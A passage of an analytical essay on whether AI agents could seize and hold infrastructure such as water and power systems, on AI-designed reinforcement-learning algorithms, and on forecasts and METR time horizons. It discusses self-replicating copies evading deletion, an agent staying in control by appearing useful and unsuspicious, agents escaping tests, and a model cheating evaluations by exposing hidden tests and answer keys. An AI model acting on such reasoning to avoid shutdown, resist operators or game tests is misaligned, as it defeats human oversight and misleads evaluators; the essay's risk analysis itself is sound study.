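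This description goes further than the tests do. The tests divide replication into separate tasks, such as obtaining computing power, copying a model's files to it and keeping the copy running, and they run in simplified environments. If a real replication required four such tasks in a row, and a model had an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Like AISI's cyber ranges, these tests also measure only a model's ability and not its motive.

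Whether the copies would spread depends on how many attempts each one can make before defenders remove it. At a success rate of 60%, two attempts are enough, because each copy then leaves an average of 1.2 successors. At 13%, a copy needs about eight attempts to average one successor. Better models will presumably raise the success rate, while defenders can reduce the number of attempts by finding copies sooner.

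Getting rid of every copy could be extremely hard. If defenders have a 90% chance of finding and deleting each of 50 copies, and the copies are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Real copies wouldn't be independent, because they would probably share software, payment methods and habits, so a clue that exposed one could expose most of them.

But even a thousand surviving copies can't send a command to the pumps once engineers have disconnected the reservoir's modem and are working the valves by hand. The copies could wait for someone to reconnect it, which operators tend to do because driving to every site is expensive, so their survival is a reason to check the equipment very carefully before putting it back online.

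### An attacker that needs the electricity

An agent that blacks out the country where its copies run also cuts off their grid power, a problem a hostile state doesn't face when it attacks another country's grid. Data centres have batteries and generators, but often with fuel for only a day or two, and fuel deliveries are difficult to arrange without telephones. Many data centres also use water for cooling. Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, told McLaughlin that one purpose of the July attacks was to show that Iran could shut off the water to America's data centres.

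Chips are a less urgent problem than power or cooling. If 10% of them failed every year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years. The power supply could fail within days and cooling within hours.

An agent trying to secure its reward for a long time would therefore have little use for a general blackout. It would need the grid to keep running, most of the staff to keep coming to work, and nobody to be able to cut off its electricity. This is much harder than causing a blackout, and the attacks in Ukraine and America provide almost no evidence about whether it can be done.

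The agent could put copies in several countries and attack only one country. That would solve its immediate power problem, but the other countries would still have working electricity, communications and police forces, and a strong interest in finding the remaining copies.

However, an agent that depends on electricity could still damage a grid through carelessness. OpenAI's agents crashed the service they were using to exchange messages, presumably by accident. An agent that looks only a few minutes ahead could damage a grid in the same way, and people would still be without electricity after the agent itself lost power.

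### Many attacks at once, threats and accomplices

One reply is that recovery has worked only because attacks have been small. In Minnesota, attackers targeted about 30 water systems over one night, but each town had its own staff, so they could all make repairs at the same time. Repairs would take longer if the towns needed the same specialists. If 100 utilities depended on one contractor with five technicians, and each repair took a technician half a day, the last utility would wait ten days. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar networks provided by outside companies, which could help an attacker repeat one success many times. It would also leave those companies' customers waiting for the same technicians.

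Failures in different services can also make one another worse. Joshua Corman, an industrial cybersecurity specialist, told Lyngaas that a hospital without water can no longer function within two to four hours. If the power fails as well, the water company's pumps stop and its technicians can't charge their phones. I expect a large, well-timed attack would last far longer than anything in the table, but it would still be disruption rather than control, and the more of a country it disabled, the less the agent would have left to use.

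An agent might not need to run the pumps continuously if it could frighten people into obeying. Suppose it turns off a town's water for an hour and threatens to do it again. If the town expects a 20% chance of another attack costing $10 million, it might rationally pay up to $2 million to prevent it. But the town could unplug the modem and hire someone to work the valves for far less. A threat works better when the victim can't find the attacker's way in, as with Volt Typhoon's hidden access. It also works better for a single payment than for a demand such as "never switch me off", which people would have to obey for years while looking for a way out.

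Human accomplices would help the agent much more. In a town with two operators, bribing one would get the agent passwords, drawings and a key to the building, which removes most of the barriers at once. An accomplice can also make repairs. But a few corrupt employees can't hold a power station against the police. An agent with enough armed supporters to do that would have something close to a state behind it, and would depend on their loyalty.

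### Where published analyses disagree

The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts in 2023 for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which isn't a statement of government policy. The office found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, although many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely. To pose one, AI would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

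The paper's account of what models can do is badly out of date, because it describes the agents of 2023, which frequently got stuck in loops. Its three conditions are still useful. Models have since come much closer to gaining control of critical systems, at least in laboratories, but there is far less evidence about whether they could avoid being switched off.

Dubber and Lazar, who write about autonomous military cyber-agents, are more worried. One remedy they propose is to keep infrastructure that works without computers. Their case is stronger in one respect than the case about an agent acting for itself, because a government would give its cyber-agent computing power, money and protection, and would have a reason to keep it running when others wanted it stopped.

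Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which sells cybersecurity to energy companies, writes in POWER that the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests were near-misses for infrastructure. He contrasts the 15 minutes AI may need to find and exploit a flaw with the months companies take to discover and recover from an attack. The contrast is a little unfair, since those months include investigation and permanent repairs, and Braham restarted its plant in 90 minutes. But the slow part of recovery still matters, because an intruder who remains hidden in the network during that time could strike again.

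### Control that operators hand over

All the barriers so far apply to an agent that starts outside the system. An operator who puts an agent in charge of a grid gives it the passwords, the drawings and a connection to the equipment, and pays for its electricity. Under AI4REALNET's plans, engineers would still supervise such an agent. Whether they could take over from it in an emergency depends on how many of them remain and how often they practise.

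Hammer writes that remote control already lets two people run a plant that used to need six. If running the plant by hand still takes six people, the company will be four short when it has to do so. An agent could take over more of the work, and after some years perhaps nobody on the staff would remember how to do it.

PauseAI UK told Parliament that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as it stood in January 2026, didn't require operators to have a way to shut down an AI system or a fallback to use afterwards. It argued that without a fallback, operators would be tempted to keep a compromised system running to avoid a blackout. PauseAI UK wants to halt AI development, but this argument doesn't depend on that aim, and it applies equally to an agent that hackers have taken over.

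Suppose that switching off the agent causes an outage costing £2 million, while leaving a compromised agent in charge would cause £50 million of damage. Switching it off makes sense only if the chance that it is compromised exceeds 2 / 50, or 4%. If a well-rehearsed fallback reduces the cost of the outage to £100,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the operators can act on a suspicion. An agent that wanted to stay in charge could do so without force, by being useful enough to make the outage expensive and behaving carefully enough to keep the operators' suspicion below 4%.

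Fear of attacks may speed up this delegation. McLaughlin reports that Braun and his partners are working with Vanderbilt University on a project, funded by the US military research agency DARPA, to train AI agents to defend water systems in real time. Such agents could greatly help a town with two operators. But to stop an attack within minutes, an agent needs the authority to block commands or disconnect equipment before a person can check its decision. A faulty or compromised agent could use the same authority to lock out the staff.

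Delegation is the most plausible route to lasting control, because the agent does not have to defeat the owners first. It is also the easiest route for people to close, by keeping switches that no software can override and staff who know how to use them. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, who has worked in the field for 28 years, has gone further. He told McLaughlin that he loves technology but has deliberately left remote access out of his wastewater system, because keeping it secure would take too much time, money and expertise.

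## Can AI design the best reinforcement-learning algorithms?

No AI system has shown that it could keep control of a power grid against the engineers who run it. If more computing power and training never produce one that can, someone would have to invent a better way to train agents, and nobody can plan when that will happen. AI that invents training methods could remove this limit. Developers could run it for longer or on more chips, so finding a new method would again depend on resources they can measure and buy.

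A better algorithm would also weaken rules based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the kind Cohen suggested to regulators. Suppose an agent becomes dangerous after 10²⁶ operations, and the law sets a limit of 5 × 10²⁵. If a new algorithm needs only a third of the computation to learn as much, developers could train an equally capable agent with about 3 × 10²⁵ operations and stay within the law.

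### Search or research?

People set up a search by choosing the problem, deciding which algorithms a computer may consider and writing the program that scores them. The computer then looks for the algorithm with the highest score. A system that did research by itself would decide which weakness of current methods was worth fixing, invent a solution and work out how to test it.

Engineers at the reservoir might have a computer search through thousands of formulas for correcting the pump agent's estimates, testing each one in a simulator they built. A good researcher might notice that the agent fails because the simulator contains no droughts, so no formula would help. The search couldn't find this problem because it can change only the formula.

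AI meets the narrow form of this milestone when a search set up by people finds an algorithm that beats the best human designs on the same tests. It meets the full form when it also does the researchers' work, including setting up the search. Whether AI has met even the narrow form depends on which tests are used, because an algorithm that excels at one kind of task is often mediocre at another.

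### Formulas that evolved

*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes and Miao, 2021) describes how Google used an evolutionary search to find new loss functions, the formulas whose values training tries to minimize. The computer represented each formula as a graph of simple operations, changed it at random and trained an agent with the result. If the agent couldn't balance a pole on a cart, the formula scored zero immediately, which saved the time of testing it on harder tasks. Formulas that also did well on those tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, became the starting points for new ones. Good formulas appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 changes, or about three days on ordinary processors.

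One of them, DQNReg, adds a penalty to the loss that DQN uses:

loss = [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + k × Q(s, a)

The squared part is DQN's own loss, and k is a small positive number. If pumping appears from experience to be worth 8 and k is 0.1, the full loss is lowest when the pump agent's estimate is 7.95. Slight pessimism helps because DQN relies on the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. For example, if two actions are both worth 8 and each estimate is equally likely to be 7 or 9, the higher estimate averages 8.5.

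DQNReg beat DQN and two other human-designed methods on all four Atari games that Co-Reyes and Miao list, even though the search that produced it used no games with images. However, that search started from DQN. When the search started from scratch, it rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the long-established idea behind the pump agent's corrections.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a more ambitious attempt, in which a computer had to learn the entire update rule from data, including what an agent should predict. This is meta-learning, which means training one system to improve the rule by which other systems learn.

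### How DiscoRL learns a learning rule

An overlapping team at Google DeepMind then built DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*. A DiscoRL agent is a neural network with several outputs. One is its policy, another estimates the value of each action, and a third makes a prediction about the policy. It also has two unusual outputs, lists of numbers called y and z, whose meaning nobody specified. The agent computes y from what it observes, and z from what it observes together with an action it might take.

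In DQN, people decided what the agent estimates and how to correct it. DiscoRL leaves most of this to a second neural network, the meta-network. Its input is a short stretch of the agent's experience, which it processes backwards from the end: the agent's outputs at each step, the rewards, and whether the game ended. From these it computes targets for the policy, y and z. The agent then adjusts its own network to reduce a loss, which *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, gives in simplified form as

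loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

Here π̂, ŷ and ẑ are the targets, and D is a KL-style divergence that measures how far each output is from its target. L_aux trains the value estimate and the prediction about the policy.

Suppose the reservoir is low at 3 a.m., and the pump agent's policy is to switch on the pump half the time. The meta-network processes the night's record, including a good reward later that morning, and sets a target of 60% for pumping. The KL divergence between this target and the policy is about 0.020. If the agent's next update raises its probability of pumping to 55%, the divergence falls to about 0.005. The meta-network never receives a game's screen images, so the same rule can train agents in games that look completely different.

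The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first its targets are useless. To improve them, Oh and colleagues ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all using the same meta-network. If η stands for the meta-network's parameters and θ for an agent's, the direction of improvement is the average over the agents of

(∇_η θ) × (∇_θ J)

The first factor is how a small change in the meta-network would have changed what the agent learned. The second is how that change in learning would have affected J, the agent's expected reward. Suppose raising one number in η by 0.01 would have changed one number in θ by 0.02, and this would have added 0.1 to the reward. Training then raises that number in η, unless doing so would lower the other agents' rewards by more. The computer has to trace these effects through a series of an agent's updates, which takes a lot of memory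 and computation.

Octave Gaspard, an independent researcher who later repeated the procedure on a small scale, reports that each DiscoRL agent was replaced by a new one after 20 to 200 million steps. The rule therefore had to work for new agents as well as experienced ones. Once the meta-network was good enough, the researchers froze it and used it to train new agents from scratch.

### What the rule learned to predict

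The numbers in y and z often jumped shortly before important events, such as large rewards. They also reflected how undecided the policy would soon be, and they depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate did.

An agent's later predictions strongly affected the targets for its earlier ones. So the meta-network had found its own version of bootstrapping, which means using a later estimate to correct an earlier one. The pump agent does this when it includes the value of its next action. Nobody has yet worked out what each of the numbers means.

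### How good is it?

Oh and colleagues trained the first version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. New agents that learned with it achieved an interquartile mean of 13.86, better than any published rule that people had designed. On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human benchmark scores 1. An interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so an agent could play about 14 of the 57 games badly without lowering it.

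Disco57 had trained on these same games, so tests on other games are better evidence that it is a good general rule. It beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games that generate new levels. It would have taken third place in a 2021 competition on NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, without rewards or subtasks tailored to the game. The second version, Disco103, also trained on ProcGen and the 30 tasks of DMLab, which take place in three-dimensional worlds. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other tests, reaching human level in the survival game Crafter.

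On Atari, Disco57 needed less running time than MuZero to reach a given level of play. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push of a box can make a level impossible, Disco103 came close to MuZero's results but didn't beat them. MuZero searches ahead before it moves, which is an advantage when mistakes are irreversible, as many would be for an agent attacking a water company.

The Atari comparison included agents that learn a model of the world, as Dreamer does. But it doesn't show how DiscoRL would compare with Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from recordings, whereas DiscoRL's agents learned from their own play.

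Discovering Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, and discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores. A single core would have needed about 7.5 and 14 years, respectively. The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, the equivalent of only three full experiments per game. These runs are cheap for a large company, but the figures cover only the discovery runs, not the researchers' work to get the method working.

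### Tests by outsiders

DeepMind released Disco103, so other researchers can use it without repeating the discovery process. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compares it with DQN on six tasks, using five agents per method and averaging their final scores. Higher scores are better on all six tasks.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
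| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Surprisingly, the record-breaking Disco103 rule lost to a method from 2015 on four of the six. However, Gaspard used small networks, gave them the contents of the game console's memory instead of pictures, and trained them for 4 million steps, compared with 200 million in DeepMind's Atari tests. His results don't contradict DeepMind's, but they show that Disco103 isn't the best choice in every setting.

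In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 on tasks where an agent has to work with a partner that is also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the agent did slightly worse than before training. The partner had evidently learned to compensate for the agent. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard human-designed method for teams.

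In a simulated kitchen, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The Disco103 rule was learned from agents that played alone, so this result is encouraging evidence that it generalizes. However, these partners were trying to cooperate, while engineers trying to win back a power grid would adapt to defeat the agent.

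### What people still supplied

The DeepMind researchers designed the agent's outputs, the form of the loss and the procedure that improved the meta-network. These choices determined which learning rules the search could reach. It could find rules that nobody had written down, but people would have had to redesign the system before it could find a radically different conception of learning. The search also improved the rule through a long series of small adjustments, each meant to raise the reward a little. That seems a poor way to find an idea that helps only once it is fully worked out.

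People had also designed all 103 environments. Gaspard tried to automate this part by using random neural networks as games, where the network determined what each action did and how much reward it earned. He trained a new meta-network on 16 of these games. Agents that learned with it did better than agents using the untrained version on all 26 games he tried, including the six in the table, though they still did worse than DQN on those six. So training on machine-made games can improve a learning rule, but Gaspard still had to design the family of networks and choose which games were worth using. His budget was also tiny compared with DeepMind's.

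Rewards are harder to automate than learning rules. A game already has a score, but someone has to invent one for running a water company, and no learning rule can correct a bad score. If users reward a chatbot for flattery, a better algorithm will only make it learn to flatter faster.

### Language models as algorithm designers

Language models can also search for better algorithms. They can write code and were trained on many papers about RL, so they can suggest a complete idea, whereas DiscoRL could only adjust numbers. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite parts of DQN, PPO and SAC (a method often used to control simulated robots). The model first changed one part at a time, with more attempts going to the parts where changes had helped, and later changed several together. Each new version got a short training run, promising versions got longer runs,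 and five finalists got full training from three random starting points.

The rewritten algorithms did better than the originals on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. But the originals were the researchers' own standard versions, which left a lot of room for improvement. Li and colleagues also tried starting from strong open-source versions of SAC on nine tasks. The median gain was only 2.6%, compared with 20% on the same tasks when they started from their own code.

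In one task, a simulated cheetah has to run as fast as possible. The language model's changes raised the score of the researchers' code from 5,094 to 9,054, but the open-source code scored 11,002 with no changes.

Some of the largest gains also depend on luck. On a task where a robot arm picks up and moves an object, Li and colleagues report an average score 141 times the original algorithm's. The three runs scored 2.9, 3.9 and 2,887, so the new algorithm failed twice and succeeded once.

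The smaller gains have a different problem. The final score comes from the same runs used to pick the best of the five finalists, so luck can inflate it. On one walking task, the reported gain was 0.4%, but the open-source code's results varied so much that if all five finalists had been exactly as good as the original, the best would still have looked about 5% better on average.

The changes were sensible, and people can read them, unlike the parameters of DiscoRL's meta-network. In 16 of 17 searches that started from the researchers' version of SAC, the winner reduced the influence of very large errors, as statisticians have done for decades. Rediscovering a good idea and finding where it helps is useful, and much of human research consists of doing this.

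### Can they improve the training of language models?

Better versions of GRPO, the algorithm that compares a model's attempts at the same problem, would matter more directly for language-model agents. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one search for such versions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed changes to GRPO, wrote the code, examined the results and used what it had learned for the next proposal. The system tried 63 variants on a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

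The best variant changed how GRPO scales rare successes and raised the overall score on six maths tests from 47.8 to 52.5. Its biggest gain was on the 2025 AIME, a contest with 30 problems. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the small model solved 13, up from 8 with ordinary GRPO. The variant did very slightly worse on two of the other tests. The researchers also used the overall score to guide the search, so this variant may have won partly because it happened to do well on these particular problems.

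*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports larger gains over GRPO from another automated search, including a rise from 67.5% to 80% on one set of contest problems. One of its algorithms limits how much training can change a token's probability, with tighter limits for tokens with large advantages. This is meant to stop a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much.

Searches like these have to judge most ideas on fairly small experiments, which can be misleading. When Khatri and colleagues let their model write longer answers, it learned more slowly at first but ended up better. A search that rejected every change that slowed early learning would have rejected this one. Testing each idea at full scale would avoid the problem, but if each test took 100,000 GPU-hours, as their longest run did, testing 64 candidates would take 6.4 million.

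### Inventing without a working example

All these searches started from an algorithm that already worked. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, removed parts of working algorithms and had language-model agents write replacements. The agents could experiment on some datasets or games. To guard against algorithms that worked only on those, the researchers tested the finished algorithms on others that the agents hadn't seen.

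The agents ran on three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS 120B. They produced a valid replacement in 55% to 71% of attempts when one part was missing, but in only 18% to 41% when all the parts were missing. Many failures came from simple programming errors or from code that assumed every dataset had the same shape as the ones used for practice.

Goldie and colleagues gave each model a chess-style rating to compare the results. Across all the unseen tests, the standard human-designed algorithms scored 1144 and the best model scored 998, which means the human-designed algorithms would beat that model in about 70% of comparisons. This is a poor result for the models, because the standard algorithms were well known and often not the best available.

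The result is also old for this field. The three models were weaker than the best closed models of their time, and much stronger models have appeared since. The comparison between easy and hard tasks will probably remain valid longer than the scores. Agents that started from working code produced valid algorithms more often than those that started from empty files (92% compared with 75%), but their algorithms often stayed close to the original.

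Goldie and colleagues also tried improving the agent that designs the algorithms. After each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the instructions for an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2. On new data in familiar fields, instructions revised over 30 different tasks gave better results than instructions revised 30 times on one task, with ratings of 1067 and 965. In fields that played no part in the revisions, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. This is a modest form of AI improving AI research, since Claude changed only the agent's instructions, not its neural network.

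### Which version of the milestone has AI met?

AI met the narrow form of the milestone on Atari in 2025, if DeepMind's results are right. Other scientists reviewed the results for *Nature*, but the 13.86 figure comes from DeepMind's own tests, and Gaspard's small experiments didn't repeat them. AI hasn't met the narrow form for RL in general. MuZero kept its lead on Sokoban, and *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* points out that the evidence comes mostly from games with a fixed set of actions, not from robots or other machines that need continuous control.

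The gains from RLDiscover, ASI-Evolve and the search by Xia and colleagues are also the developers' own figures. They show that language models can improve existing training algorithms, at least in small experiments. None of the searches tested whether a language model had produced the best algorithm for training large language models.

None of this work meets the full form. Xia and colleagues come closest, because Gemini proposed the ideas and interpreted the failures, but people chose GRPO as the algorithm to improve, picked the model and the maths problems, and set the weights in the overall score. A system that did all this itself might still make slow progress. In RLDiscover, the gain fell from 20% to 2.6%, which suggests that improvements get harder to find as the starting point gets better. Part of the fall occurred because the open-source code was already close to the maximum score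 on some tasks, so no algorithm could have improved it much.

### Would a better algorithm make a more dangerous agent?

DiscoRL improves the learning rule, but an agent that practises only on games still learns nothing about passwords or power stations, so a higher score on Atari doesn't by itself imply a more dangerous agent.

A better rule could make an agent more dangerous in an environment that does contain those things. If the pump agent's score depends on one pressure sensor, a better learner will discover sooner that it can get a good reading without supplying the town. It might also find ways to do this that a weaker learner would never find.

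Learned rules are also harder to check for incentives to tamper. Everitt and colleagues could work out which designs give an agent a reason to tamper because people had written down what those agents were trying to maximise. With DiscoRL, people specified only the meta-network's goal, which is more reward for the agents. The targets that shape each agent come from a network that nobody fully understands. The predictions that jump before a large reward show that these agents learn to anticipate reward, but not that they choose actions to get it. If a language model writes the rule as ordinary code, engineers can at least read it before they use it.

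The work on GRPO is the most relevant to infrastructure, because language models already have the knowledge that game-playing agents lack. A better training algorithm could make a model more reliable at each step of a long attack, without new knowledge or a larger network. It is unknown whether the new versions of GRPO would do this, since their designers measured the gains on maths problems, and Mehta and Chen's training experiments showed that a gain on one coding test may not carry over even to another.

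## When do researchers expect AI to do this work by itself, and how uncertain are they?

In his two podcast interviews, Cohen neither predicted when AI would design leading RL algorithms nor defined such a system. He did define superhuman AI for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, saying that "for pretty much any task we can do, it could do it better". That is a much higher standard, since an AI system could excel at RL research but be poor at other tasks, such as teaching children. On Hear This Idea, he thought it plausible, though not particularly likely, that agents advanced enough for his argument were another 80 years away. He still advised the MPs to prepare for an early arrival, because preparing too soon would only leave people with extra time.

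### Who has named a date?

OpenAI has the most specific target, which is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it. OpenAI announced this target in October 2025 along with an easier one, an automated research intern by September 2026. The intern would do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had met the easier target by its own measurements.

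Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated the odds that an AI system will build its successor with no human involvement, The Decoder reported in May 2026. In September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, used tentative extrapolations to estimate when AI might automate research projects that last for months, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers.

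Other forecasts concern general ability. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has one question about "weakly general" AI, which must pass several tests including a conversation and an Atari game, and another about a general system that must also assemble a model car.

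| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Conditions | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | AI better than the best human AI researchers | September 2027 | One scenario, somewhat faster than its authors' median forecasts | April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target | October 2025 |
| Jack Clark | AI builds its successor unaided | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | A personal estimate | May 2026 |
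| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI automates research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue | September 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | All the listed tests passed by one system | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | Includes a test with a robot | July 2026 |
| FRI | AGI | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 | June 2026 |
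| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | January 2024 |

### Why can't we average the dates?

The forecasters were answering different questions, and small differences in a question can change the answers a lot. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would outdo people at every task, and their median answer was 2047. It asked others when machines could take over every occupation, and their median answer was 2116, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

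The entries also differ in kind. March 2028 is a goal, which a company may choose partly to motivate its staff and impress investors. Clark gave probabilities, which reach 50% sometime in 2028. FRI's experts typically gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, and 2050 is their median date if it does. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it doesn't pass 50% until after 2050.

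The forecasts are also not independent. AI Futures relies heavily on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and other short-term forecasts probably do too. An error in those measurements would shift several forecast dates at once.

OpenAI's date of 2028 and the FRI experts' date of 2050 are for different milestones, so both could be right. Averaging them would give 2039, which neither group gave for any milestone. AI might automate most AI research in 2028 and take another two decades to outperform good lawyers, architects and therapists, although such a long gap would be surprising if automated research sped up progress.

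These forecasts estimate when AI could do research by itself, not when it could seize infrastructure. An automated researcher would have no motive to seize a power grid unless its training had given it one, and it would still have to deal with engineers who can work the switches by hand. The forecasts don't give an earliest date for a seizure either, because models have already taken over AISI's hardened network and moved Booz Allen's robotic arm without being able to run a research programme. A better automated researcher might lead to a dangerous agent sooner by inventing the training method that produces it, but how much sooner depends on the method.

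### What does a time horizon measure?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which AISI also uses for its cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

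p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly p(t) falls as tasks get longer.

For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. Those figures imply that β is about 0.84. On this curve, the model would complete 12% of tasks that take a person 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, but its horizon at 99% success would be only about four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones. The four-minute figure is therefore a rough illustration, but a useful one for considering an attack that has to work the first time.

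A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every 16-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would have helped only with the mixed ones.

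The people METR hires start each task with about as much context as a freelancer would have. Someone who had worked on the same software for years might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace two hours of that person's day. METR also counts a thousand one-hour problems as repeated one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task. A task counts as long only if its parts depend on each other, as they do when someone is finding a fault in a complex system and each repair exposes another fault.

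### When would a model complete a month's work?

We can estimate when models will complete 167-hour tasks from how many times the horizon has to double and how long each doubling takes. It has to double 3.4 times (log₂(167 / 16)) if it starts at 16 hours, or 5.8 times if it starts at 3.1 hours. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. AISI and Anthropic later estimated about four months.

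| Doubling time | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (March 2027) | 17 months (October 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (July 2027) | 23 months (April 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (May 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |

The dates are counted from May 2026, when METR published the result for Mythos Preview. They differ by up to two and a half years, although all the calculations start from the same model and assume that growth stays exponential. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR also sees no sign that growth is slowing. But it acknowledges that an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, and that small changes in the early data lead to very different estimates of where such a curve would level off.

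The starting point is also uncertain. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the model's 50% horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model that starts at 55 hours reaches 167 hours in about six months, and one that starts at 8.5 hours takes about 17 months. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

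### How much does cheating matter?

METR (2026) ran into a different problem in June, when it detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

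Sol's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. The difference is about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. Sol had already passed the 167-hour mark in June 2026 if cheating counts as success, but the trend wouldn't reach that mark until about October 2027 if it counts as failure.

Neither extreme is a good estimate of what Sol can do. Counting every run in which it cheated as a failure probably understates its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them all as successes is worse for predicting when AI will do research by itself, because a model that finds the answer key has done no research, and real research problems don't have an answer key. But exploiting an unintended weakness is the skill that matters for attacking a network.

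### Is real research harder than the tests?

By November 2026 METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did less well at tasks requiring judgment. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

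This is what we would expect if much of the progress has come from RL, since no program can check whether a research direction was worth choosing. A researcher who designs RL algorithms needs to be good both at tasks a program can score and at tasks that require judgment. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on both kinds before its release in September. One task was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, scored by time, and another required the model to judge conceptual arguments.

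However, a low score on a difficult test doesn't prove that AI can't do research. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering 11 fields, including AI that improves AI. The best model scored 12% overall, but the benchmark is deliberately hard, and the overall score mixes AI research with law, finance and biology.

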